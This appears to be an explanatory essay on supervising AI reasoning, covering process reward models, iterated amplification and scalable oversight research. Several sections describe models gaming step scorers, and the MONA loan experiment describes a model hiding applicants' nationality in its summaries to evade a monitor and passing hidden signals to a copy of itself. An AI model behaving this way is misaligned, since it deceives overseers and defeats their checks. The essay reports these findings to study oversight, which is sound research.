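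An error also makes later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that AI agents had fallen into repeating their earlier mistakes in 20% to 48% of failed attempts, depending on which of three tests they were taking. This doesn't affect the 60% figure, because there an answer already counts as lost at the first error. But it does make an agent less likely to recover from a mistake it could otherwise have corrected.

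A model that checks its own work probably won't catch four errors in five. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, models don't reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest of the three models tested corrected only 16.7%. If a check repaired 26.8% of errors and introduced no new ones, it would raise the ten-step success rate from 60% to only about 69%.

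Voting can do better when the errors are random. If three independent answers to a step are each right 95% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system sampled at least three answers for every move and chose between them by voting. This shows that a long chain of steps needn't fail. But each move in this puzzle follows from a simple rule, and a model's mistakes are mostly slips that it won't repeat. If a model misunderstands how public trust affects vaccination, it may well give the same wrong answer all three times.

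What the checker looks for also matters. In *SheetMind*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 221 spreadsheet tasks. One version of their checker tested after every action whether the current subtask was complete. It rejected 76% of actions, largely because the subtask still needed more actions. Another version checked only whether the action had done what it was meant to, and it rejected 4%. This second version raised the share of tasks completed correctly by 4.5 percentage points.

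Splitting the spreadsheet tasks into subtasks raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. But the share of tasks where the system claimed to have finished and the contents were wrong fell from 33% to 25%. Most of that drop came from tasks that became failures the system could report. When nobody can grade the answers, this may be more useful than a small gain in accuracy, because people at least know not to use those answers.

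### Solving the parts but not the whole

A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues coined the term "compositionality gap" for how often this happens, as a share of the questions where the model gets every sub-question right. They put it at around 40%.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found the gap in newer models too. In one task, a model is given the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and has to produce the year the book's author was born. It may answer correctly when asked who wrote the book (John Boyne) and when asked what year Boyne was born (1971), but still get the year wrong when given only the title. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini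 had a gap of 18%, against 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first.

Some of this gap probably comes from what models see in training. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes an experiment with invented biographies. Training on combined facts helped a model answer new combined questions about the people in those examples. It didn't help at all with people whose facts had only appeared separately.

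Decomposition avoids much of this problem, because once the system has written down "John Boyne", the next step is an ordinary question about his birth. But somebody still has to combine the answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tested this on 354 mathematics problems. For each problem, a strong model wrote a roadmap, which is a list of intermediate results leading to the answer. The researchers then gave six other models each problem alone, with the roadmap, and with both the roadmap and the correct answer to every step. They also tested the models on each step separately.

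On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, the model could solve every step by itself but never solved the whole problem, even when given the answers to all the steps. It had eight attempts at each step and eight at the whole problem with each kind of help. Removing likely grading errors lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

These figures don't show how common such failures are in general, because Wang and colleagues had chosen problems where a small model solved the parts but not the whole. Some roadmaps also left out a step needed to connect the others. The researchers then re-examined 18 problems they had classed as genuine failures to combine the steps. Another small model, given the roadmap and the step answers, solved 16 of them at least once. Five of the problems had faulty reference answers. At least one failure looks real, because the model solved both steps on every attempt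 and was given both answers, but still failed the whole problem all eight times. A different model with the same help solved it six times out of eight.

The quality of the split matters as well. One of the six models solved 96 of the 354 problems without help, and 96 again when told in general terms to break the problem down. It solved 123 when given a roadmap for the particular problem, and 140 when also given the answers to the steps. However, the strong model that wrote these roadmaps could see the reference solution, and someone splitting an open research question has no solution to work back from.

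The same weakness appears when models search for evidence. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports that, on scientific questions that need several pieces of information, most wrong answers came after the model had found the right evidence. The model picked the wrong item, merged separate items or gave an answer too vague to count. A supervisor therefore has to check how the model combined the pieces, even after approving each one.

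### When the parts share an assumption

Combining answers is even harder when each is only probably right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose there is an even chance that a system is dangerous, and each of the ten findings favours "safe" by two to one. If the findings are independent, each one halves the odds of danger. After all ten, the odds are 1 to 1,024, which is a chance of about 0.1%.

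Now suppose there is a fixed one-in-five chance that a shared assumption is false and makes all ten findings worthless. If it is false, the chance of danger is still 50%, which contributes 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, to the total. The case where the assumption is true adds less than 0.1%. The total is therefore about 10%, a hundred times the earlier figure. Ten more findings based on the same assumption would cut the earlier figure to about one in a million but leave this one at about 10%.

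In practice, the findings should often change the one-in-five chance that the research method's assumption is false, which is treated here as fixed. Whether the chance rises or falls depends on what the method would show if the assumption were false. For example, a sound method might give a favourable result two-thirds of the time for a safe system and one-third of the time for a dangerous one. If a broken method gives favourable results at random, half the time, ten in a row suggest that the method isn't broken, and the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 1.5%. If a broken method always gives favourable results, ten in a row suggest that it is broken, and the chance of danger is about 48%. So a judge who has approved all ten findings still needs to ask what the method would have shown if it didn't work.

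The runner could face the same problem. Iron tablets can darken stools, so people in a placebo trial may guess which tablets they are taking, and this could affect how tired they say they feel. Someone who screens one trial at a time might reasonably call this a small risk in each. But if guessing exaggerates the benefit in one trial, it probably does so in all of them, and averaging the trials won't remove the exaggeration. The runner could add a sub-question about which weaknesses the trials share, though this only helps with weaknesses that somebody thinks of.

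Errors can also coincide when one AI model answers all the sub-questions, because the answers share whatever mistakes it picked up in training. Bowkis and colleagues point out that findings can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent, so comparing them in pairs isn't enough. An AI system could pick out a few key studies so that there is less to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

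Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help. They don't think existing proposals for supervising advanced AI through decomposition deal with such dependence well, because most treat combining the answers as straightforward. They also suggest having AI systems forecast sets of related events. If a system treats those events as independent, comparing its forecasts with the outcomes would reveal the mistake.

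## Training a model on its reasoning steps

Training takes far more graded steps than people can supply, so developers train a second model to do the grading. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score for how likely its final answer is to be right. Nearly all the evidence about these models comes from mathematics, where researchers can later check the scores against known answers.

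### Building a step scorer

Developers first have a language model write many solutions to each problem, with one step per line. People or a program then label each step 1 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't, and the scorer learns to predict these labels. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome model computes a single probability, p = ORM(q, x), from a question q and a complete solution x. A process model computes a probability for each step, pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), from the question, the earlier steps and the step itself.

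If step i has label yᵢ and the scorer gives it probability rᵢ, training makes the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [yᵢ ln rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − rᵢ)]

The sum runs over the labelled steps. An outcome model uses the same formula with a single label for the whole solution.

Take a small problem. A clinic has 200 doses of a vaccine, uses 60% of them on Monday and half of the rest on Tuesday. How many are left? The answer is 40. Here is a solution that goes wrong, with scores that a scorer might give it:

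| Step | Solution | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% of 200 is 120, used on Monday | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 200 − 120 leaves 80 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Half of 120 is 60, used on Tuesday | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80 − 60 leaves 20 | none | 0.60 |

Step 4 has no label because labellers often stop at the first mistake. After a mistake, it is unclear what counts as a correct step. In step 4, for example, the subtraction is right but the 60 is wrong. The loss for the three labelled steps is −(ln 0.98 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.80), or about 0.29. If the scorer had given step 3 a score of 0.90, the loss would have been about 2.37, and training would have pushed that score down.

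To compare whole solutions, developers usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. This solution gets 0.11 by multiplication and 0.20 by the lowest score. A correct solution with step scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.97 gets 0.81 and 0.90, so it ranks higher under both rules. The two rules can disagree because multiplication slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.97 each multiply to 0.74, while four steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.81, so multiplication ranks the shorter solution higher and the lowest score ranks the longer one higher.

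Developers can use the finished scorer to pick the best of many solutions, which leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. They can also use the scores as rewards to train that model.

### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision. The DeepMind researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One version imitated full solutions written by people. Another wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right final answer. Each version attempted every test problem 96 times and gave its most common answer. The imitating version got 22.3% of the problems wrong and the answer-trained version 23.5%, although the answer-trained version needed only the final number for each training problem.

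Their steps differed more. Among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found a faulty step in 11.4% of those from the imitating version and 19.8% of those from the answer-trained version. These figures are noisy because each rests on only 200 solutions and raters sometimes disagreed. The 11.4% would be 4.8% if both raters had to object, and 18.0% if one objection were enough. Some of the faults are also mild. In the example that Uesato and colleagues print, the arithmetic is right, but one sentence describes a man who "goes out 6 face masks every day".

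Uesato and colleagues also trained both kinds of scorer and used each to pick among the imitating version's solutions. The process scorer, trained on 9,856 step labels, reduced final-answer errors to 14.1% and faulty steps to 3.5%. The outcome scorer did almost as well, with 14.8% and 4.4%. It seems to have learned to check steps without being trained to, because its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a bad step seldom leads to a right answer. In other areas a bad step can lead to a better measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

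OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had the larger effect on the field, and used harder problems and far more labels. People labelled the steps in solutions that GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, producing a training set of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed people solutions that the current scorer rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the scorer had missed. In smaller experiments, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

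In the test, each scorer chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the process scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome scorer for 72.4%, while the most common answer was correct for 69.6%. On 234 newer questions from science and mathematics exams, the process scorer chose correctly for 72.9% and the outcome scorer for 63.8%.

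The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the gap could have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with small models that all learned from the same solutions, using their large step scorer in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every data set size. The researchers think Uesato's team found a tie because they had few step labels, and a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels. Neither this experiment nor the large one used the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiments are evidence that step labels produce a better scorer of finished solutions, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a model is trained to get high scores from it.

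### Where the step labels come from

Human step labels might make up for a missing answer key, since a person can see that step 3 in the table halves the wrong number without knowing that 40 doses are left. But neither study tested whether people can label the steps of a question that nobody has answered. Uesato's annotators saw a reference solution, and Lightman's saw the correct final answer, which the researchers provided because it can help labellers "resolve their own misunderstandings". OpenAI also needed the answers to find its convincing wrong solutions.

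Even with the answers available, labelling the steps was expensive and error-prone. Lightman's team collected over a million labels to get 800,000 it could use, and admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on trial problems. Uesato's team used school word problems, and still discarded about a fifth of its data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous. Open research questions would presumably be more ambiguous and cause more disagreement.

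*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labellers with automatic scoring. A model continued from a given step eight times, and the step's score was the fraction of continuations that reached the known answer, so six out of eight gave 0.75. The paper also used a cruder label, which was 1 if any continuation reached the answer and 0 otherwise. On MATH problems, a scorer trained on the cruder labels beat an outcome scorer by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on which of three models wrote the solutions.

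Rollout labels get more training signal from each known answer, but they still need that answer to determine which rollouts succeeded. The cruder label is also uninformative when answers are easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, eight random guesses include at least one right answer 99.6% of the time, so almost any step would get a 1, even a bad one.

Most other automatic step labels also depend on knowing the final answer or outcome. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro is given the correct final answer when it labels each step. For agents, it is often unclear whether a single action was right, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate this from how the task turned out. With this method, if an agent searched for evidence to predict vaccine policy in 2056, developers could not label that search until 2056.

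Proof checkers can label reasoning steps without a known answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. This helps with unanswered questions only if someone can state the steps formally so that they can be checked, which isn't possible for most steps in a forecast.

### Step scorers trained without any labels

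In May 2026, a method appeared that uses neither step labels nor final answers. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, start from the fact that a language model's predictions already contain some judgement about whether a step is right. They take a solution and guess where its first mistake is. They put a plus sign after every step before that point and a minus sign after the suspected step. Then they read off the probability that the language model gives to each sign. The score for a first mistake at step j is

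S(j) = ln pⱼ⁻ + Σ ln pₜ⁺

where the sum covers the steps before j. If the guess is that there is no mistake, every step gets a plus sign and the first term drops out.

For the vaccine problem, suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.70 after the four steps. A first mistake at step 3 scores the logarithm of 0.51 (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60), and no mistake at all scores the logarithm of 0.24 (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.70). Step 3 is therefore the better guess, and the comparison doesn't use the correct answer, 40.

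Such guesses are fairly poor when the model judges each solution alone. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore place about 13 marked solutions in a row, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and add up the scores. They then use reinforcement learning to train a scorer to make guesses that raise this joint score. The joint score can also be high if every solution gets the same verdict, whatever its errors, so they add a penalty when more than about three-quarters of the verdicts are "wrong from the first step" or "no mistake".

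The scorer was trained on OpenAI's solutions with the labels removed and tested on ProcessBench, where annotations mark the first mistake, if any, in each solution. The benchmark's main measure combines accuracy on faulty and on flawless solutions. The scorer got 58.3 on school problems and 39.8 on the hardest set, compared with 49.8 and 26.6 for the same language model judging one solution at a time. This is a clear improvement, but the scorer is still weak, finding the first mistake in 34% of faulty solutions to the hardest problems.

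It did no worse than supervised scorers at picking the best of eight solutions, with 60.1% correct across three tests. But the comparison barely separated the scorers, since all ten got between 60.0% and 60.8%, although a perfect one would have reached 69.1%. On the 500 problems that Lightman's team had used, every scorer got 86% or 87%, picking from eight attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters. The 2023 result on those problems was 78.2%, picking from 1,860 attempts by a version of GPT-4.

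Scores made without an answer key were also used as rewards to train a small mathematics model. Surprisingly, the model averaged 47.3% on the three tests, compared with 43.2% when the same model was trained on whether its final answers matched the answer key.

All of these tests were in mathematics. The language model behind the scorer had probably been trained on many correct worked solutions, so its initial judgements of the steps were good enough for further training to improve. Gadetsky and colleagues say that the method needs a language model that can make meaningful judgements about correctness. As with voting, the training would probably not correct mistakes that the model makes every time, and the joint score would reward the scorer for agreeing with them.

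### Whether outcomes alone are enough

When outcomes are available, developers may not need step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under a certain condition, learning from total rewards isn't fundamentally harder than learning from a reward at every step. They fit step rewards to the totals, much as a shopper could work out prices from bills that show only totals. If apples and bread cost 5 together, apples and milk cost 4, and bread and milk cost 3, then apples cost 3, bread 2 and milk 1. They then pass the fitted rewards to any learning algorithm that expects step rewards.

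Their theorem bounds the error in estimating how well a new policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, would do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts with known totals and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage, which is the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some situation more often than the policy that produced the data. To keep the same guarantee for a task twice as long, a developer needs eight times as many attempts with known totals. That is a large increase, but researchers had feared a much larger one. If the data had to cover whole sequences of actions, and the new policy were twice as likely to take each of 20 steps, the coverage factor would be 2²⁰, or about a million.

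The saving depends on different sequences passing through the same situations. A language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single actions is then as demanding as covering whole sequences. A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also found that step feedback has an exponential advantage when a system learns from its own attempts as it makes them. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether Lightman's step labels did better because of some real advantage or because the methods for learning from outcomes were poor.

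The theorem assumes that every attempt has a total score, which is not the case for questions without known answers. A thirty-year forecast made today has no total score from which to work out the scores of its individual steps, and greater coverage cannot supply one.

### Gaming the step scorer

A scorer can judge ordinary solutions well and still be easy to fool. OpenAI's step scorer missed a mistake in a problem about two people who each have a bag of five coloured balls. One ball moves from the first bag to the second, and then one moves back. The solution counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, but there are ten, because the second bag briefly holds two balls of the same colour. The faulty step looks plausible. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards steps like this, because it rewards whatever scores highly. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*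 (2026) points out that the usual tests measure whether a scorer can find errors or rank solutions, but not how well it withstands this pressure.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to raise the product of its step scores. It then solved 14.2% of the MATH test problems, while the same model trained by checking final answers solved 39.8%. On a set of hard problems, the step scores rose quickly during training, but the number of correct answers hardly changed. The scorer used in training gave the resulting solutions an average of 0.51, while a second scorer not used in training gave them 0.03. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, lost less than a point on the same test, so this training doesn't always cause a large drop.

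Gadetsky and colleagues saw cruder failures. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a scorer trained on human labels, the model began to give blank answers after about 30 rounds, and the scorer rated them highly. With their own unsupervised scorer, the same model trained for about 100 rounds before it began to write one sensible step and then stop. Two mathematics models trained with the unsupervised scorer finished training without any sign of gaming it. The researchers don't fully know why their scorer is more robust.

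Some gaming comes from how developers turn step scores into rewards. A rollout label of 0.75 estimates a 75% chance of success from that point. If a model receives a reward of 0.75 for each step that leaves this chance unchanged, it can earn more by adding such steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists this kind of length gaming as a weakness of process scorers. Rewarding the change in the chance of success gives the model nothing for these steps. Jia and colleagues prove that this method preserves the best policy, while rewarding the chance itself can produce the wrong behaviour.

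Scorers are also least reliable on hard problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing scorers typically fail to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. Agrawal and colleagues found that a strong scorer gave low scores to many correct solutions on a harder set. People would most want a step scorer for problems at least that hard.

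Their remedy is to use the answer check whenever it distinguishes between a model's attempts, and to use step scores only when every attempt fails and the check gives the model nothing to learn from. Each step's reward is then the sum of its own score and those of all later steps, compared with the average for that problem. This raised the small model's result on the MATH test from 39.8% to 41.6%. The same method reached only 34.0% without the answer check, a situation similar to training on questions with no answer key. Comparing steps with one another avoided most of the damage from gaming, but the model still learned less than it would have from the answer check alone.

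### Approval that ignores results

Another remedy is MONA, a Google DeepMind method that stops a model from gaining reward by using one step to rig the next. The reward for each step is rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later.

The loan experiment shows what this prevents. A language model rewrote each loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A model could therefore get every decision right only by conveying nationality in the rewritten text in a way the monitor missed.

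Ordinary training produced a model that hid applicants' nationality in its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described very little disposable income instead. The monitor flagged neither summary. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its results.

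Farquhar and colleagues then tried a sensible-looking approval signal that was easy to produce. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model instead of an overseer, and used the quality of the resulting loan decision as the approval. The smuggling came back, because the model learned to use the tone of its summaries to pass hidden information to the copy. Math-Shepherd makes its labels in much the same way, by continuing from a step and checking where it leads. Such rollout labels therefore don't provide MONA's protection, which requires approval to depend on whether a step looks like a good idea rather than on where it leads.

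On a question without an outcome, following this rule gives up no information, since there is no result to consult. But MONA still needs a way to judge the last step. In the loan experiment, the reward for that step came from a known correct decision, and on an open question an overseer would have to judge it too. The overseer needn't be very accurate. In a simulated grid where an agent pushed boxes into a hole, fairly noisy approval still produced good behaviour, provided the agent could also look a few steps ahead.

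The loan summaries are also a reason to be wary of written reasoning, since each one reads like a fair description of the applicant. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that the steps a model writes don't necessarily represent its internal reasoning, and Byrnes gave a similar warning a year later. Recent models also solve more problems without any visible reasoning, which limits what we can learn from judging written steps.

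## Building training answers out of smaller answers

If people or models can answer the parts of a question, their combined answers can serve as the label that the question lacked. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, which repeats this process so that the answers from one round help to build answers to harder questions in the next.

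### One round of amplification

The method needs a person who can split questions and a model that is still learning to answer them. A round goes like this:

1. The person takes a hard question and asks the model a sub-question that would help.
2. The model answers. The person asks more sub-questions in the light of the earlier answers, and then combines everything into an answer to the hard question.
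3. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, which is choosing sub-questions and combining answers. It can then produce many more combined answers without taking up the person's time.
4. The main model trains on the hard questions paired with the combined answers. It learns to give such an answer directly, without splitting the question.
5. The improved model answers the sub-questions in the next round.

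The first three steps are called amplification because a person working with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone. The fourth is distillation, training a model to produce in one go the answers that a slower process worked out. At first the model answers at random, so the person correctly answers only the questions that need no help. Once the model has learned these, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones.

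OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the method assumes that people can identify the smaller components of a task and can do very small tasks themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. They don't need to be able to judge the whole task.

Christiano and colleagues had long-range questions in mind, such as which of two designs for a city's public transport to choose when new data on the results would take ten years to arrive. The person could ask what each design would cost, whom it would serve badly and what might go wrong, and then decide how much each answer matters. Those decisions involve values as well as facts, and the model would learn both. Splitting up the question needn't be efficient. If ten copies of the model working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

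### Sixty-four moves

A permutation of 64 numbered seats is a list of where the person in each seat moves next, with no two people moving to the same seat. Where does the person in seat 5 end up after 64 moves?

To find where someone in seat 5 will be after 64 moves, the person splitting the question first asks where they will be after 32. Suppose the model answers seat 41. The person then asks where someone in seat 41 will be after 32 moves, and the model answers seat 12. Seat 12 becomes the training label for the 64-move question. The model learned its 32-move answers in the same way from pairs of 16-move answers, which came from 8-move answers, and so on. Six halvings reduce 64 moves to single moves, which anyone can look up in the list. An odd number needs one extra look-up, so 13 moves become 6, 6 and 1.

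Without training between levels, the question would break down into a manageable 64 look-ups, but a question with ten parts at each of six levels would break down into a million. With training, the model can already answer 32-move questions directly, so each new label takes only two calls to it. The model may also find its own route to the answer, since it learns from the combined answers and doesn't have to follow the split.

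### What the 2018 experiments trained

Christiano and colleagues trained small networks on five toy tasks. One was the seat puzzle, with up to 63 moves. The others were finding a variable's value in a chain of 64 definitions, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, finding the shortest path through a network, and finding the label of the tree that a point belongs to. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the correct answers. The amplified models learned all five tasks almost as fast without those answers, but used about twice as much computation per question.

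A hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The researchers used it between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. They expect a similar reduction on real tasks, because splitting a question is easier than solving it. But the program could always split the question, so the experiments provide no evidence that people can do this for a transport plan.

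The look-ups at the bottom level were also always correct. A thirty-year forecast of vaccine policy can't be reduced to look-ups like these, because splitting a guess about public trust only produces smaller guesses.

### How errors grow

In the seat puzzle, one wrong sub-answer normally ruins the result. Suppose the look-ups are perfect, but at every level the model makes a fresh mistake in 2% of its answers. An answer is then right only if both sub-answers are right and the model adds no mistake of its own. If aₙ is the accuracy at level n and the mistakes are independent,

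aₙ = 0.98 × aₙ₋₁², which gives aₙ = 0.98^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Moves | Level | Answers that must all be right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 94% |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 87% |
| 16 | 4 | 15 | 74% |
| 32 | 5 | 31 | 53% |
| 64 | 6 | 63 | 28% |

The 64-move figure is 28%, and one more level would lower it to 8%. A check that catches four in five new mistakes would raise the 64-move figure to 78%. Reaching 90% would require an error rate of about 0.17% per answer.

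The 2018 models did much better than the table because their error rates didn't stay fixed. They trained on easy and hard questions at the same time, and accuracy on the easiest soon approached 100%. At each level, the combined answers were only slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down. Some of the splitting programs also checked the sub-answers. For example, the shortest-path program tested whether the proposed next point on a route was connected to the current one, and compared it with a second candidate. If the sub-answers were inconsistent, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer.

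Developers can run checks like these without an answer key, but then they can't tell how many mistakes the checks missed. Christiano and colleagues moved on to larger puzzles once the model matched at least 85% of its training answers. The match rate measures how well the model imitates the combined answers, so a model could pass by copying wrong ones.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, studied how errors grow in a simpler loop, where a model trains on its own answers to slightly harder problems without splitting them. They started with correct answers to sums of up to 16 digits, written backwards, and added one digit per round. The model was still almost perfect at 100 digits. If it had lost 2% of its accuracy in each of those 84 rounds, it would have been right only about 18% of the time,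 so the real loss per round must have been tiny. On multiplication and mazes, however, early mistakes spread through later rounds, which the researchers call an "error avalanche". Filtering the answers by length or by majority vote prevented this.

Errors can also build up when models supervise other models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) analysed chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. They estimated that oversight across a gap of 400 Elo points would succeed 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. In chess, a gap that size means the stronger player wins about ten times as often as they lose. The estimated success rates fell further for stronger systems.

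### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) was the main test of these ideas on a real task. Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a typical task when the work was split into smaller parts.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This continued for another level or two until one summary covered the whole book. The model could also see summaries of earlier parts of the book. At every level, labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons.

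Labellers judged each summary only against the text that the model had been given. At the higher levels that text was itself a set of summaries, so nobody had to read the book, but mistakes from lower levels could go unnoticed. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he wanted "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would have had no reason to object to a summary that repeated the mistake.

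The final test used 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had never seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also received these scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average. They tended to list events without connecting them, and they could miss a theme that built up through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

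The finished summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, as we would expect if errors accumulate. A summary can contain a mistake and still be useful, so errors didn't accumulate as they do in the seat puzzle. If a single error among some 220 summaries had been enough to spoil the result, a 2% error rate would have left only about 1% of books with a good final summary.

Extra training at the higher levels didn't help. Models trained only on the opening passages and one summary of them did about as well as models trained on whole books. Wu and colleagues are unsure why, but they found that labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Errors in lower-level summaries may therefore worsen both the answers and the labels at higher levels. The researchers suggest letting labellers consult the original text when something looks confusing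 or contradictory.

The experiment left out two parts of iterated amplification. A program split all the text by length, so no person or model had to decide how to divide the task. The researchers also didn't train a model to summarise a whole book directly, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once. Some newer models can read a million tokens, which removes that obstacle.

### Helping a person judge the answer

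Answers to smaller questions can also help a person evaluate a model's answer that was not built from them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this recursive reward modelling. Developers first train a model on a task that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a plot. They then train a second model on a harder task, such as writing a novel, and a person uses the first model's summaries to help grade the novels. Other assistants might check the grammar or follow how a character develops. The second model can then help someone grade a third.

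Iterated amplification trains a model to reproduce the combined answer, whereas recursive reward modelling rewards any answer that the assisted person approves of. A model trained the second way can find a better answer than the parts would have produced, but it can also exploit whatever the graders overlook. Leike and colleagues warn that if the checks leave out one aspect of the task, training may push that aspect in any direction. If nobody checks a novel for plagiarism, for example, the model could raise its score by copying. They propose having one model list the checks and another look for omissions. When GPT-5-mini split up a suspicious gardening conversation, none of its subtasks were about deception, which suggests that such a list would need careful review.

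For the method to work, evaluating an answer must also be easier than producing it, and the assistants' tasks must be simpler than the task they help to judge. These assumptions seem reasonable for novels and perhaps for research papers, which reviewers already assess without repeating the work. They are less clearly reasonable for a policy forecast, where judging an assumption about public trust may be as hard as making a good one.

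Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that each added check also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, and a true claim passes 97% of the time because the person checking occasionally makes a mistake. Five independent checks let through 3% of false claims and 86% of true ones, while ten let through 0.1% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some of the invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

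The closest recent test with people is *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 32 graduates answer exam questions, write critiques comparing pairs of other people's answers, and then write critiques comparing pairs of those critiques. On one set of mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for plain answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Later judges had more work to draw on, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote among plain answers that takes about as much total effort. Critiques of critiques beat that vote by 1.6 to 8.8 percentage points across the five kinds of question.

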